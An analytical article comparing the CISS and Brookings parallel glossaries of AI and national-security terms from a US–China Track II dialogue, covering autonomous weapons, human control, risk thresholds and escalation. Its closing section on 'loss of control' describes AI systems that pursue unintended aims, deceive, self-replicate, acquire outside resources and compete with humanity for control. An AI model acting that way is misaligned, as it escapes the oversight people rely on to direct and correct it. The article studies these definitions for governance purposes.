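# The CISS–Brookings glossaries and the gap between US and Chinese AI terms

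## Why the two teams wrote parallel glossaries

Since October 2019, the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have convened Chinese and American experts for unofficial talks on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security. The talks produced two glossaries, one by each team. The institutes first published them on 30 August 2024 and added terms in 2025 and 2026. The entries cover military hardware, AI techniques, command and control, and the risks of advanced AI. The two lists share most of their headings, so a reader can compare the Chinese and American definitions of the same term and see where they differ.

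The experts' dialogue is Track II, diplomats' term for unofficial talks among scholars and former officials. Unlike officials in Track I talks, the experts do not negotiate for their governments, and either government can ignore what they write. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, defended Track II talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said participants can try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability" about the results, and that serving officials rarely have time for such long discussions. He conceded that a Track II group can never claim better access than a Track I group.

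### How the dialogue began

In a January 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), CISS deputy director Xiao Qian gave the Chinese side's account of how the dialogue began. In July 2019, Tsinghua's World Peace Forum held a special session on AI and its governance. Afterwards, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who then chaired CISS, and proposed a US–China dialogue. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October 2019, according to CISS.

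Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, gave two reasons for it at the same webinar. The first was the fear of an arms race, in which each side might arm because the other was arming and stumble into a conflict that neither wanted. Systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, had persuaded many people that AI was advancing very fast, and talk of a race was growing in both capitals at a time of low trust and little communication. The second reason was the history of nuclear weapons. In his account, norms against proliferation had emerged between two powers first and then spread, so two leading AI powers seemed a sensible place to begin.

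Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, list CISS, Brookings, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the organisers of the early rounds. John Allen was then president of Brookings. Berggruen and Minderoo provided the funding. After the opening round in Beijing, the teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Minderoo, the foundation of the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, has remained the more visible funder. It co-hosted the eighth round in Milan, and in January 2025 Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who heads the American team, said the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo. CISS (2026) reported that more than 40 members of the two teams attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026.

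Meserole recalled a precedent for the glossaries: before the first rounds, each team circulated memos setting out its own understanding of a topic. He thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. A side that believes the other does not understand these failures and will neglect safeguards has a reason to cut corners and deploy sooner itself. Reading the other side's memo weakened that reasoning, without requiring either team to adopt the other's account.

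### The argument about terms

Both institutes justify the glossaries by pointing to a lack of shared terminology, though they describe the resulting problem differently. CISS's *Interim Report* on the dialogue, published in April 2024, says the "absence of a unified AI terminology system internationally hampers deep multilateral governance exchanges". Kahl gave the American account at the January 2025 webinar, saying that participants had noticed early on that they lacked a shared set of definitions for key AI terms, and that this was "a limiting factor for gaining precise understanding of each other's views".

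These complaints call for different remedies. CISS was writing about multilateral exchanges and the lack of a shared global vocabulary, which only an agreed terminology could fix. Kahl was describing a meeting between two teams, who can manage without a common definition of a term as long as each knows what the other means by it. A pair of national definitions is enough for that.

Neither statement mentions arms control. CISS wrote of "governance exchanges" and Kahl of views on "critical questions", while *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary of April 2024, referred to discussions about AI and national security. The participants did not claim that missing definitions hold back arms control between the two countries, though this is a natural inference, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to say which weapons it covered. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow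 who worked on the Chinese glossary, addressed arms control in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later collection of essays by the Chinese team. He listed the difficulty of verification and a persistent lack of strategic trust as obstacles, but not terminology.

Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, made a more ambitious case for working on terminology. She told the webinar that when she joined the project, everyone agreed that AI risks needed managing, but people kept having to ask which risks they meant. Some looked to her like familiar cybersecurity worries that AI had merely amplified. Comparing definitions gave the teams "conceptual meeting points" when other substantive dialogue between the two countries had become hard, and it let them map where their perceptions of risk diverged. On this view, disagreements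 over definitions are findings worth recording.

The case for the glossaries rests on the participants' experience. Neither Kahl nor Dong described a time when the teams misunderstood each other because they lacked a definition, and the interim report contains no example. That is understandable, since both sides kept the talks private for years, but outsiders have to take the participants' word for how large the problem was.

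### From lists of terms to published entries

The teams created a Terminology Working Group at the seventh round of the dialogue. It first met by video link on 10 August 2023. The experts had a preliminary discussion of the glossary's framework and table of contents (CISS, 2023) and agreed that each side would prepare its own explanations of specific entries. At a second meeting, on 19 September, they discussed 25 "overlapping entries" (CISS, 2023). Ten days later, the first of the Milan round's three sessions covered core terms (CISS, 2023).

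By the time of the interim report, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 "achieving joint interpretation". The teams discussed the first six in Munich in February 2024: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and autonomy and automation (counted as one term).

CISS dated the counts to "February 2023", probably a slip for February 2024. In August 2023, six months after the supposed date of the counts, the experts were still holding a preliminary discussion of the table of contents. The figure of 25 first appears in the meeting reports in September. Dong said that she became directly involved through the working group that month, but her account shows only that the group existed by then. CISS also gave the number of dialogue rounds "as of February 2024" in the same document.

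The September meeting report suggests that "joint interpretation" refers to 25 headings that appeared on both lists and whose interpretation the experts still had to discuss, rather than 25 agreed definitions. If that is right, 39 of the Chinese proposals and 17 of the American ones had no counterpart on the other side. The published texts fit this reading. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 26 numbered entries in five groups: weapons, intelligent or autonomous platforms, the underlying technologies, action and control, and the human-machine relationship. The American list opens with the same five groups, and each team wrote its own definitions under them.

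Both teams looked first to their governments' publications for wording. The American team drew on the Department of Defense's dictionary of military terms, its directive on autonomy in weapon systems and the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government. The Chinese team used the People's Liberation Army's dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia, a 2022 national standard for AI vocabulary and a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022.

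Official sources did not define every term. The American team borrowed from a UN research institute and a Washington think tank to define robotic swarms, and assembled its definition of "unmanned surface vessel" from other definitions on its own list. The Chinese experts compiled their definition of "intelligent weapons" from two decades of Chinese scholarship. They also noted that Chinese usage has only similar concepts for "chain of command" and "decision point", and defined those instead.

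The second batch of terms concerned risk. At the twelfth round, in Munich on 13–14 February 2025, the two sides put forward 20 risk-related terms, and each then wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings published its nine definitions on 15 March, and the CISS web page is dated 22 March. Both institutes released definitions of a tenth risk term, "loss of control", on 20 January 2026, according to the release date on the CISS page for its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

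### Two texts and not one

People often describe the result as a joint or shared glossary. China Daily, reporting on the January 2025 webinar, called it a "shared glossary" that gives experts from both countries a common framework. At the webinar, Forrest spoke of a "common glossary", and Xiao cited five nuclear powers' 2022 joint glossary of nuclear terms as an encouraging precedent. In September 2023 the teams themselves still planned to settle the principles of a "US-China joint glossary" and publish it as such.

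By April 2024 the plan, or at least Brookings' description of it, had changed. Brookings said the experts had compared what the relevant agencies of their governments had published, rather than seeking "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". None of the speakers at the webinar said when or why the idea of a joint text was dropped. The method may partly explain the change, because a team can't accurately report its own government's usage if it alters the wording to reach agreement with the other side. A compromise between unofficial experts would not have described either country's practice.

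The introduction to the American list, Brookings (2024), refers to "parallel glossaries", one by each country's experts, and links to the Chinese texts on a separate site. It says that the definitions, including those that quote government documents, are not official or authoritative, and that official policy will supersede them. The Chinese title, *Interim Findings*, is similarly modest.

"Bilingual" is also misleading because the Chinese team wrote both the Chinese and English versions of its work, and they differ in places. CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), the Chinese-language edition of the first glossary, adds a passage on "third-generation" AI to the entry on artificial intelligence. It also gives detailed references for the entries on trustworthy AI, including Chinese government position papers. The English edition has neither, so readers need the Chinese one to find the official documents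 behind those definitions.

The third release is the easiest to mistake for a joint text, because CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) prints Chinese and English together, section by section. The Chinese and English versions both give the Chinese team's definition of "loss of control". The American team's definition, which differs, is on the Brookings page.

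### Who wrote the entries

The Chinese team named fourteen authors for its first glossary, most of them scholars of international relations or law and CISS staff. Two of them, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, worked at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army. Zhu directs its institute for defense technology and strategic studies, and Xie is a professor of intelligence science. Two more, Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling, are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University, another military institution. Neither Zhu nor Xie appears on the list of team members that CISS had published in April 2024, although Zhu had helped to close the Milan round in public the previous autumn. That list ended by mentioning "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

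Zhu and Xie both held posts at a military university when the glossary came out, although Track II is usually understood as a meeting of people outside government. Their presence and the heavy reliance on military reference works give some reason to think that the Chinese entries are close to the vocabulary the Chinese armed forces use, but they do not make the entries Chinese policy.

A comparable check is harder on the American side. Brookings credits "the U.S. experts involved" in the dialogue and names only the people who coordinated, edited and designed the page. Besides Kahl, Meserole and Edelman, the participants known from public events include Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed war games for the talks, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic, who chaired a session in Milan. It is not public which of them drafted or reviewed a given definition. The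 Chinese side is even more open about who wrote its text on "loss of control", which names a single author, Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law.

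## How each side defines autonomous weapons and human control

As of March 2026, international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2024 glossaries help to explain why. Under the heading "autonomous weapons", the American team defined the term, while the Chinese team made a policy argument about which of these weapons states should prohibit.

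The American entry quotes Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets" with no further action from its operator. Operator-supervised systems, which a person can override but which can attack without further input, also count. The definition covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons and does not imply that armies should or should not have them. The directive sets requirements for such weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text to reporters, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

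The Chinese entry reproduces passages from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), including the misprint "Parities" for "Parties". China submitted the paper to a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In these passages, China warns that general bans could harm countries' legitimate defence, and proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. The entry does not explain what makes a weapon autonomous. The working paper comes closer to explaining this in a sentence where China asks states to concentrate on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", but the glossary team left that sentence out.

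The marks of an unacceptable weapon appear in a separate entry, on weapons systems. There are five:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries a payload and means sufficient to kill.
2. Full autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls the task at any stage.
3. No means of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
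5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings while operating, and its functions grow beyond what people expected.

China's own paper rightly calls for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. If the order to launch counts as human intervention, hardly any weapon is fully autonomous. The evolution requirement seems to exclude a weapon whose makers trained its software in advance and then froze it, even if the result is unpredictable.

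### Whether all five marks must hold at once

According to the English glossary, unacceptable systems "should meet, but not be limited to" the five characteristics, and the Chinese wording is equivalent. "Should meet" suggests that a weapon needs all five. "Not be limited to" could allow further conditions, which would make the class even smaller, or it could mean that the five are only examples.

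The working paper is clearer. In it, China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit systems "with all of the five characteristics", modelled on the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The Chinese team left this paragraph out of the glossary, so readers who have only the glossary miss the best evidence on this point. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the UN talks, also treats the five characteristics "as a package". It contrasts them with other proposals to outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Those proposals do not also require a weapon to be indiscriminate or to evolve.

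If a weapon must have all five characteristics, the definition covers very few weapons. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so using a weapon with the fourth characteristic would be unlawful even without a new treaty. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop. An online forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes researchers who concluded that the definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for legal regulation. The Chinese delegates those researchers interviewed did not think the definition was narrow. They expected that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States.

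The 1995 ban on blinding lasers fits the delegates' view. States agreed to it before such lasers were in general use, and banning a weapon that nobody has yet can be worthwhile. But such a ban would do little about drones with autonomous targeting, which already exist, as the forum post points out.

### A munition that an operator can call off

Suppose a munition circles over an area, recognises armoured vehicles with its own sensors and dives on one. An operator watches by video link and can call off the attack until the last few seconds, but does not have to approve it first.

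In the US text this is an autonomous weapon system of the operator-supervised kind. The operator's power to override it makes no difference.

The munition has the first of the Chinese marks, lethality. Whether it has the second, full autonomy, is debatable, since its operator is present but may do nothing. It lacks the third because the operator can stop it. If it attacks only armoured vehicles and runs on fixed software, it also lacks the fourth and fifth. It therefore appears to fall outside the unacceptable class and looks more like an acceptable weapon, which may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

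A treaty banning autonomous weapons as the US defines them would therefore ban the munition, while a treaty banning the class China considers unacceptable would not. The first treaty is unlikely, because the Pentagon directive allows such weapons and the Chinese paper argues against general prohibitions. A more realistic danger is that both governments promise to renounce "autonomous weapons" without defining the term. China could then keep fielding the munition in good faith while American officials, using their own directive's definition, considered it a breach.

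The two categories also serve different purposes. The Pentagon's category covers the weapons subject to its internal rules, whereas China's unacceptable class covers those China would be willing to see banned. The American category should therefore be compared with all autonomous weapons in the Chinese scheme, including the acceptable ones. If autonomous functions and a lethal payload are enough to make a platform an autonomous weapon under that scheme, both sides would call the munition an autonomous weapon and neither would want to prohibit it. Their disagreement would then be smaller than the two entries suggest.

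Without its video link, the munition falls into a gap in the Chinese scheme. Nobody can recall it after launch, so it cannot be acceptable. But it still attacks only armoured vehicles and does not learn, so it lacks two of the five marks of an unacceptable weapon and belongs to neither class. China's paper contains no proposal for such weapons, although a weapon that nobody can recall is an obvious candidate for regulation.

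### Human control of the same munition

Neither government uses "meaningful human control" as its official standard. The Chinese team opened its entry by saying that this is "not an official military term" and that scholars developed it in their papers. The American entry has no such note, although its definition comes from a primer that Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology. US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, instead requires designers of autonomous weapons to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The American team put that phrase under "trustworthy AI", where someone looking up human control could easily miss it. A commander might exercise this judgment in deciding where and when to launch a weapon, without controlling it in flight.

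The American entry on human control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, ensure effective control. None of the three specifies a moment at which a person must act.

The Chinese entry does specify that humans confirm the weapon's actions at critical points in the mission, such as target verification, lock-on and the moment before the strike. The aim is to avoid relying exclusively on the predictions or judgment of sensors and weapons.

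The munition with the video link could pass the American test if the officer who launches it knows that there are enemy tanks and no civilians in the area, understands how the munition recognises a tank, and has trained on a well-tested system. She would then have made an informed decision, even though the munition chose the particular tank. One could object that she knew nothing about the actual target until the munition found it, and the entry leaves unclear whether knowing the type of target is enough. The Chinese test is harder for the munition to pass because it requires human confirmation, and the munition attacks unless someone objects.

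To meet the Chinese account of human control, the munition would have to get human approval before each strike. But if it could never attack without approval, it would no longer be an autonomous weapon under the US definition. Taken literally, the Chinese account therefore excludes most uses of the weapons that Americans call autonomous. The exception is a weapon that can attack without approval but that its users have set to require it.

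That strict reading does not fit easily with the Chinese team's category of acceptable weapons, which must always remain under human control. The munition seemed to qualify because its operator can halt it, but it does not qualify if control means confirmation. Under "trustworthy AI", the Chinese team gave "human control" as another name for controllability, which includes being able to supervise a system, intervene in it and stop it. The munition meets that standard. The Chinese team did not indicate which sense applies to acceptable weapons. An American negotiator would need to ask, since the answer determines whether a whole class of supervised weapons is acceptable to China.

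The two teams also define "chain of decision" differently. The American team describes ordinary targeting doctrine, from studying potential targets to checking whether a strike complies with the law of war, and does not mention AI. The Chinese team describes an AI system that identifies the target as friend or foe, verifies its identity and confirms that it is a legitimate object of attack. This seems to assign the machine a confirmation that the entry on human control reserves for people.

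In the Chinese original, published by CISS, humans give the "final confirmation" (*zuihou queren*, 最后确认) at the critical points. The English edition omits "final". The Chinese wording removes much of the difficulty because it allows the machine to check the target first, with a person still giving the final confirmation.

### Differences of language and differences of policy

The Chinese text also resolves other ambiguities in the English. The English glossary calls the third mark of an unacceptable weapon "irreversibility", which might suggest permanent injury, particularly as the next entry describes non-lethal weapons as having reversible effects. The Chinese term, 无法终止性, means only that nobody can terminate the weapon's operation. The English glossary also says acceptable weapons must "allow human intervention at any time", a condition that a weapon could meet if an operator could redirect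 it but not stop it. The Chinese condition is stricter and requires that people be able to halt the weapon at any time, as does the English version of the UN paper.

The team translated "meaningful human control" as 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control". The Chinese name is arguably weaker than the English one, because a weapon can serve a human purpose without a human having much control over it. But the definition is strict and does not depend on the word "purposeful", so this looks like a translation choice rather than a Chinese attempt to weaken the standard.

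The two editions differ over how close the Chinese equivalent of "chain of command" is. The English edition gives "command relationship" as the most similar Chinese term, while the Chinese edition says this is what Chinese speakers call a chain of command. The American definition is a succession of commanding officers and the Chinese one is a continuous line of authority from the top of the command structure to the basic combat unit, but for most purposes they mean the same thing.

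In American doctrine, a "decision point" is a point in space and time at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team substituted *dingxia juexin* (定下决心), the commander's act of deciding, after receiving orders and judging the situation, what the troops will do. Even if both governments held the same view of human control, a rule that a human must be present at every "decision point" could therefore mean a series of moments planned in advance in English and a single act of command in Chinese.

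The Chinese entry on swarms, unlike the American one, also covers computer clusters. Its first definition, which the team took from the national standard for AI vocabulary, is of an "artificial intelligence cluster", a collection of computing units under unified control that may consist of AI servers. The Chinese word *jiqun* (集群) means both a cluster of computers and a swarm of machines. A second definition, from a Chinese textbook, describes simple individuals that achieve a complex task by cooperating without centralised control. The American definitions concern robots that coordinate their actions, with "some degree of mission-level human direction" in the case of an intelligent swarm. A treaty limiting "intelligent clusters" could apply to a data centre if its drafters relied on the Chinese entry. There is no sign that China wants such a rule, and the drafters could avoid the problem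 by writing "groups of armed drones".

Some of the language problems are in the Chinese text. The English entry on explainability sensibly distinguishes explaining a decision from arguing that it was the best one available. The Chinese version contrasts explanation with giving reasons for "achieving necessary superior properties", which makes little sense. The Chinese team listed an international standard in English among its references for this entry, so the Chinese wording is probably a poor translation.

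The American and Chinese definitions of transparency differ in substance, so better translation would not reconcile them. The American entry defines transparency as the extent to which information about an AI system is available to individuals, including how it was designed, trained and deployed. Under the Chinese definition, humans should also be able to understand how a system works, but transparency must not harm national interests or those of stakeholders. The restriction is just as strong in the Chinese edition, which cites a Foreign Ministry position paper on AI ethics.

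The US armed forces keep secrets too, so the two countries may differ less in practice than in their definitions. But if the two governments promised each other transparency about military AI, the Chinese definition would already allow some refusals to disclose information, whereas the American definition would need a separate clause to allow them.

The main entries on trustworthy AI also differ in kind. The Chinese team listed what developers ought to do, such as putting people first, protecting privacy and keeping AI under human control. The American team asked how to know whether a system deserves trust, and conceded that no method currently exists to measure users' trust in AI. The Chinese definition would suit a declaration of principles, but neither definition would much help a negotiator who wanted a test that a system could fail.

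### Changes since 2024

The American definition of an autonomous weapon may soon be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording quoted in the glossary still seems to be in force.

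Outside experts disagree about how far the revision should go. CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would move the American category further from China's unacceptable class, because the first characteristic of that class is a lethal payload, which software alone does not have. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposes tighter definitions instead, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

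The revision could also weaken the rules attached to the definition. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the memorandum as speeding up AI adoption and reversing several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved some on autonomous weapons. A new directive might keep the existing definition but change what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires in practice.

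The Brookings entry for "unmanned platform" was already out of date when the glossary appeared, because it cites the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the 2023 version had cancelled more than a year earlier. The American team also relied on the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI for several definitions, including those of machine learning and autonomy. By February 2026 the office that oversees the responsible use of military AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a government audit. The definitions still stand, but the Pentagon has few people to check that its forces follow the policy behind them.

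The Chinese team's sources also vary in age. In the English glossary, CISS took its definition of AI from the 2018 edition of a government-backed white paper on standards, but used the 2021 edition for the AI life cycle. The 2022 working paper still seems to be the fullest public statement of China's two classes of autonomous weapons. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a meeting of the same UN convention that November, supports further talks on these weapons but neither repeats nor revises the five marks. It also doesn't include the more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution that China called for in 2022.

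## How each side defines catastrophe, escalation and loss of control

In March 2025 the American team added nine terms about risk: catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, out-of-control AI-powered military crisis, strategic stability and dual-use technology. The Chinese team also defined nine terms that month, but searches for the full text of its glossary found only the abstract on CISS's web page, which does not name the terms. Most of the American definitions therefore appear below without a Chinese counterpart. The exceptions are controllability, which the Chinese team had defined in 2024, and "loss of control", which both sides defined in the 2026 release.

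### Thresholds from Cold War planning

Brookings defines catastrophic risk as the danger that an event will permanently harm at least 20% of a country's people, make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, or both. The damage to infrastructure must be immediate but need not last. The definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world.

Twenty per cent of the population is about 68 million people in the United States, 280 million in China and 1.6 billion worldwide. An event that killed 60 million Americans would not meet the population threshold for a catastrophe. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so even the death of everyone in China would not count as an existential catastrophe unless half the world's infrastructure or livable environment were also lost.

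The infrastructure threshold is much easier to reach because it has no minimum duration. Under a literal reading, a power failure that disabled half of a country's infrastructure for an afternoon would be a catastrophe even if nobody died. The American team is very unlikely to have meant that, and a treaty that borrowed the definition would need to set a minimum duration.

Both entries cite *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office in the 1960s. They were writing about how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, officials settled on enough to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry in retaliation for an attack. They called this capability "assured destruction".

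Enthoven's office calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number of warheads would raise those shares to 21% and 72%. Beyond that, each extra warhead would add less damage for its cost.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) is blunter about where the percentages came from. Air Force commanders had asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted a ceiling, so his staff made "arbitrary assumptions" to find one. The magazine sympathizes with the Air Force, but it quotes one of McNamara's own aides, William Kaufmann, who called assured destruction "a white lie" and a way to fend off the Air Force.

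The American glossary team borrowed the planners' standard but changed it. The team replaced industry with infrastructure or livable environment, and counted either that damage or the deaths as enough, whereas the planners required both. The attack with 100 warheads would not have met the planners' standard because it killed too few people, but it would be a catastrophe under the glossary if it damaged infrastructure as badly as industry. The existential threshold appears to be the team's own extension, since the planners' figures covered only the Soviet Union.

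The borrowing has some merit. A 1976 Air Force study text, which the magazine reprinted in abridged form, described assured destruction as the ability to destroy an aggressor "as a viable society", and the end of a viable society is a reasonable idea of national catastrophe. But McNamara's staff chose the percentages to deter Moscow and cap a budget. They did not establish that a country that lost a fifth of its people could never recover.

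Scholars usually treat the inability to recover as central to existential risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) describes an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example through extinction. A war that killed two billion people would be existential under the American team's definition whatever happened afterwards, but under the institute's it would depend on whether the survivors could rebuild, as Europe did after losing at least a quarter of its population to the Black Death.

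Other researchers also use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts, counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, for example, as catastrophic harm. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing such harm by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. A Chinese official who heard this finding and looked up "catastrophic" in the American glossary would think the experts meant permanent harm to tens or hundreds of millions of people.

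In a September 2025 commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, Dong Ting of the Chinese team argued that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models", the most advanced AI systems, presents American technology companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. The glossary's definition of existential risk mentions neither companies nor AI, though her criticism may be true of the wider American debate.

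### Control, escalation and stability

The American glossary defines controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage an AI system's decisionmaking process and output". On a strict reading, no large neural network is controllable, because researchers only partly understand how such networks reach their outputs. The definition also leaves out the power to switch a system off, which the glossary covers under governability. That principle, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020, requires engineers to design systems so that people can detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system that misbehaves.

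The Chinese entry on controllability in CISS's 2024 glossary calls for the power to stop a system, human judgment in both its development and use, and accountability mechanisms that make a human ultimately responsible. The glossary covers understanding how a system reaches its decisions under transparency and explainability instead. A system with a reliable off switch and inscrutable reasoning could therefore meet the Chinese definition of controllability but not the English one. A negotiator who wanted an off switch would have to use the term "governability" with the Americans and "controllability" with the Chinese.

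The two American entries on escalation share a core definition, which the team adapted from a RAND primer for military planners. They define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of military activities that crosses a significant threshold or provokes a response that does. A threshold is significant if even one participant considers it significant, so a state can escalate by crossing a threshold it did not know about.

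Whether escalation is intentional depends on what the state had in mind, but the entries are drafted so loosely that one act can fit both definitions. Suppose a government deliberately sends more armed drones along a disputed coast, and its rival sees the larger patrols as a step towards war. The escalation might be intentional because the government meant to increase the patrols, but it is also unintentional because the government did not anticipate crossing a threshold. "Unintentional" is the more sensible description, but a rival that wanted to justify retaliation could quote the entry for intentional escalation.

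Escalation that begins with a machine is harder to classify. Unintentional escalation is defined as resulting from "a state's actions", and lawyers could dispute whether a drone that fires because of a software fault is acting for the state. The entry on an out-of-control AI-powered military crisis partly addresses this problem. Such a crisis can begin when the design or failure of an AI-powered military asset sets off a technological chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly, or at all.

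Loss of control can also begin without any malfunction. A government may use an AI-powered asset deliberately, by accident or without authorisation, and then no longer know which of its own moves will escalate the conflict or whether the other side's escalation is intentional. This is probably the most useful idea among the nine entries, but it depends on how confident governments are in their own judgment. The definition would exclude two governments that confidently misread each other, even though they might be in greater danger than two that knew they were confused.

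The American team defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither actor has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The definition covers conventional as well as nuclear force. Because it depends on rational incentives, two countries could meet it even if their automated systems were liable to start a war by mistake.

Some Chinese scholars use "strategic stability" more broadly. *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), by the Shanghai researchers Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, examines how AI in American armaments affects both crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability suffers if AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely, and arms-race stability suffers if AI sets off a new competition in weapons or makes arsenals more opaque. An arms race that gave neither side a reason to attack would therefore damage stability under Ding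 and Jiang's definition but not under the American one. They do not speak for the Chinese glossary team, which may define the term differently.

The entry on dual-use technology covers goods and technologies with both civil and military applications. Its examples include software and high-end electronics, and it cites an archived State Department page on the European Union's export-control lists. Almost any general-purpose AI model would fit this definition, so the term does not help anyone decide which models to restrict.

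### Two accounts of loss of control

The teams took longer on "loss of control". Experts from both countries worked through specific scenarios in Dubai in November 2025 and came to understand each other's concepts better, according to Tsinghua CISS's December 2025 report on the thirteenth round. Li Qiang dated the Chinese entry 28 December. The term was on the agenda again in Munich in February 2026, a few weeks after both definitions had come out, and CISS described the task there as "clarifying terminology".

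The American team defined loss of control as a context in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment, in which the system pursues aims people didn't intend, and a capability to deceive, self-improve and self-replicate. The list of causes is open, so a jammed radio link that cut an autonomous drone off from its operators could also qualify.

Li's entry, which CISS published, acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. He started from the ordinary meaning of "control" in a Chinese dictionary and a book on command and control. Under his definition, control is lost when the system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or when humans cannot exercise effective oversight and intervention.

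The American team therefore treats misalignment as a possible cause of loss of control, and considers a misaligned system still under control as long as people can direct and oversee it. Li considers a system out of control once it departs from its intended objectives, even if someone can still switch it off.

The two definitions also differ slightly in logic. The American one describes a person as "unable to direct or oversee" a system, which ordinarily means the person can do neither. Li expects humans to be capable of both oversight and intervention, so losing either one counts as loss of control. If an operator can watch an AI agent empty a bank account but cannot stop it, Li's definition clearly applies. The American one applies only if either inability is enough, which the American team probably intended but the wording leaves unclear.

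Broad definitions like Li's also appear outside China. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes in its definition of loss of control a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which is at least as broad as Li's wording about objectives. Definitions also differ on whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not require the loss to be irreversible. Neither glossary entry specifies whether the loss must be permanent, so both could cover one that lasts only a minute.

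Li drew heavily on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guidance document from 2025. The passage he used as a reference for his definition describes an AI whose intelligence leaps unexpectedly and which acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The American entry also includes self-replication, but not self-awareness. Li's own definition requires none of these things and would apply to much less dramatic failures.

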